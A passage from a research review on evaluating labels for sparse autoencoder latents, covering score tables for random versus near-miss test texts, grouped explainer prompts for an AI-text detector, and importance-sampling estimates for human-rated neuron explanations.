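| GPT-2 | 0.714 / 0.720 | 0.672 / 0.648 | 0.665 / 0.715 | 0.629 / 0.619 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.704 / 0.704 | 0.638 / 0.661 | 0.626 / 0.708 | 0.589 / 0.615 |
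| Pythia-1.4B | 0.734 / 0.755 | 0.665 / 0.663 | 0.669 / 0.743 | 0.554 / 0.631 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.791 / 0.766 | 0.713 / 0.684 | 0.645 / 0.737 | 0.594 / 0.608 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.764 / 0.779 | 0.673 / 0.700 | 0.586 / 0.699 | 0.625 / 0.621 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 / 0.772 | 0.691 / 0.689 | 0.831 / 0.733 | 0.779 / 0.581 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.786 / 0.757 | 0.705 / 0.705 | 0.789 / 0.751 | 0.684 / 0.629 |
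| Gemma 2 9B | 0.777 / 0.746 | 0.675 / 0.666 | 0.728 / 0.757 | 0.626 / 0.629 |

The random latents better indicate how ordinary labels perform. Near misses lowered these latents' scores in all 32 comparisons. For standard autoencoders, the average fell from 0.79 to 0.68 in the first table and from 0.76 to 0.68 in the second. The scorer therefore misordered about one pair in three with near misses, compared with fewer than one in four with random non-activating texts.

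The activating texts were the same in both tests, so recall can't explain the drop. The scorer often rated near misses as more likely to activate the latent than texts that did activate it. Some of these labels are probably too broad, but low latent sensitivity or a scorer that can't apply a precise label would have the same effect. The appendix doesn't separate these causes.

Testing on random texts also exaggerated the differences between models. With Qwen as the explainer, standard scores for random latents ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 on random texts and from 0.64 to 0.71 on near misses. Gemma 2 9B scored highest on random texts, at 0.833, but ranked in the middle on near misses.

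How much bypass appears to help depends on the choice of non-activating texts. On random texts, bypass improved the scores of important latents in GPT-2, the three Pythia models and Qwen 2.5 7B, whichever model wrote the labels. On near misses, the improvement was still clear when Qwen wrote the labels. When Mistral wrote them, scores rose by 0.077 for Pythia-1.4B and by less than 0.03 for the other two Pythia models, and fell slightly for GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B.

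Llama 3.1 8B's important latents are an odd case, with a standard score of 0.78 even on near misses. Some of them fire almost only on the first token of a text. Because the test excerpts end at the target token, the excerpts for these latents are unusually short, and a scorer may recognize them by their length without understanding what the latent does.

The researchers trained these autoencoders themselves. The dictionaries are small, at about 9,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B and 14,000 for Gemma 2 9B, so the scores don't apply directly to Gemma Scope or Llama Scope. In a wider dictionary, a latent's nearest neighbours are probably more similar to it, which would make the near misses harder still. Every label also came from the same mixture of examples, so the tables can't show whether a top sample would have led to labels that exclude more near misses.

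### Grouped prompts and weighted tests

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) groups the explainer's examples by activation strength, whereas most explainers get one mixed list. The paper uses Gemma Scope latents to build a detector for AI-written text whose decisions a person can check, so each latent needs a reliable label. For each latent, the researchers sort documents into quantiles by highest activation and add a group on which the latent is inactive. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reads short snippets from ten documents, arranged by group, and writes a label of at most 20 words. The grouping shows it how the text changes as activations weaken and where they stop. However, the inactive documents are not near misses, so they may do little to prevent a broad label.

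The test has the same structure. Gemini uses the label to predict which group each of 50 documents came from, and the score is the rank correlation between its predictions and the true groups. The detector keeps only latents that score about 0.7 or higher.

How strict this is depends on the number of groups. If every group has the same number of documents, a label that perfectly separates active from inactive documents but gives no information about activation strength would score 0.71 with four active groups, which is enough to pass, but only 0.5 with ten.

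Tests with human raters are expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that having three people check one description against a whole image collection would cost about $600. Showing raters only the top-activating images is cheaper but measures only recall on strong activations. A random sample would hardly ever include an image that fits the description.

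Their solution is importance sampling. Let $a_i$ be the neuron's activation on image $i$, and $c_i$ whether the image fits the description, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The goal is the correlation between them, which is the average of $a_i c_i$ over all images. The most efficient method is to show raters an image with a probability proportional to the size of $a_i c_i$. Since $c_i$ is unknown before anyone has rated the image, a cheap image model supplies a guess $\hat{c}_i$:

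$$q_i \propto |a_i\,\hat{c}_i + \epsilon|, \qquad \hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{p_i}{q_i}\,a_i\,c_i.$$

Here $S$ is the set of $n$ images the raters see, $p_i$ is the chance of picking image $i$ in a uniform draw, and the small constant $\epsilon$ gives every image some chance of being picked. The factor $p_i/q_i$ corrects for uneven selection by giving less weight to images that the method picks more often than a uniform draw does.

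The 2026 version of *Beyond Top Activations* reports that this reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and that a better way of combining raters' answers reduces the cost by another factor of three. The earlier version reported factors of 30 and five. The experiments used neurons in vision models, but the weighting would work for text too.

It would also let researchers use a test with many near misses to estimate how a label performs on a whole corpus. Suppose near misses make up 1% of the non-activating texts in the corpus but half of those in the test, and a label rejects 70% of them and 99% of the other texts. Its unweighted specificity would be 0.845, which shows how loose the label is. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the corpus gives 0.987, which is the figure to use for predicting how many false alarms the label would cause in practice.
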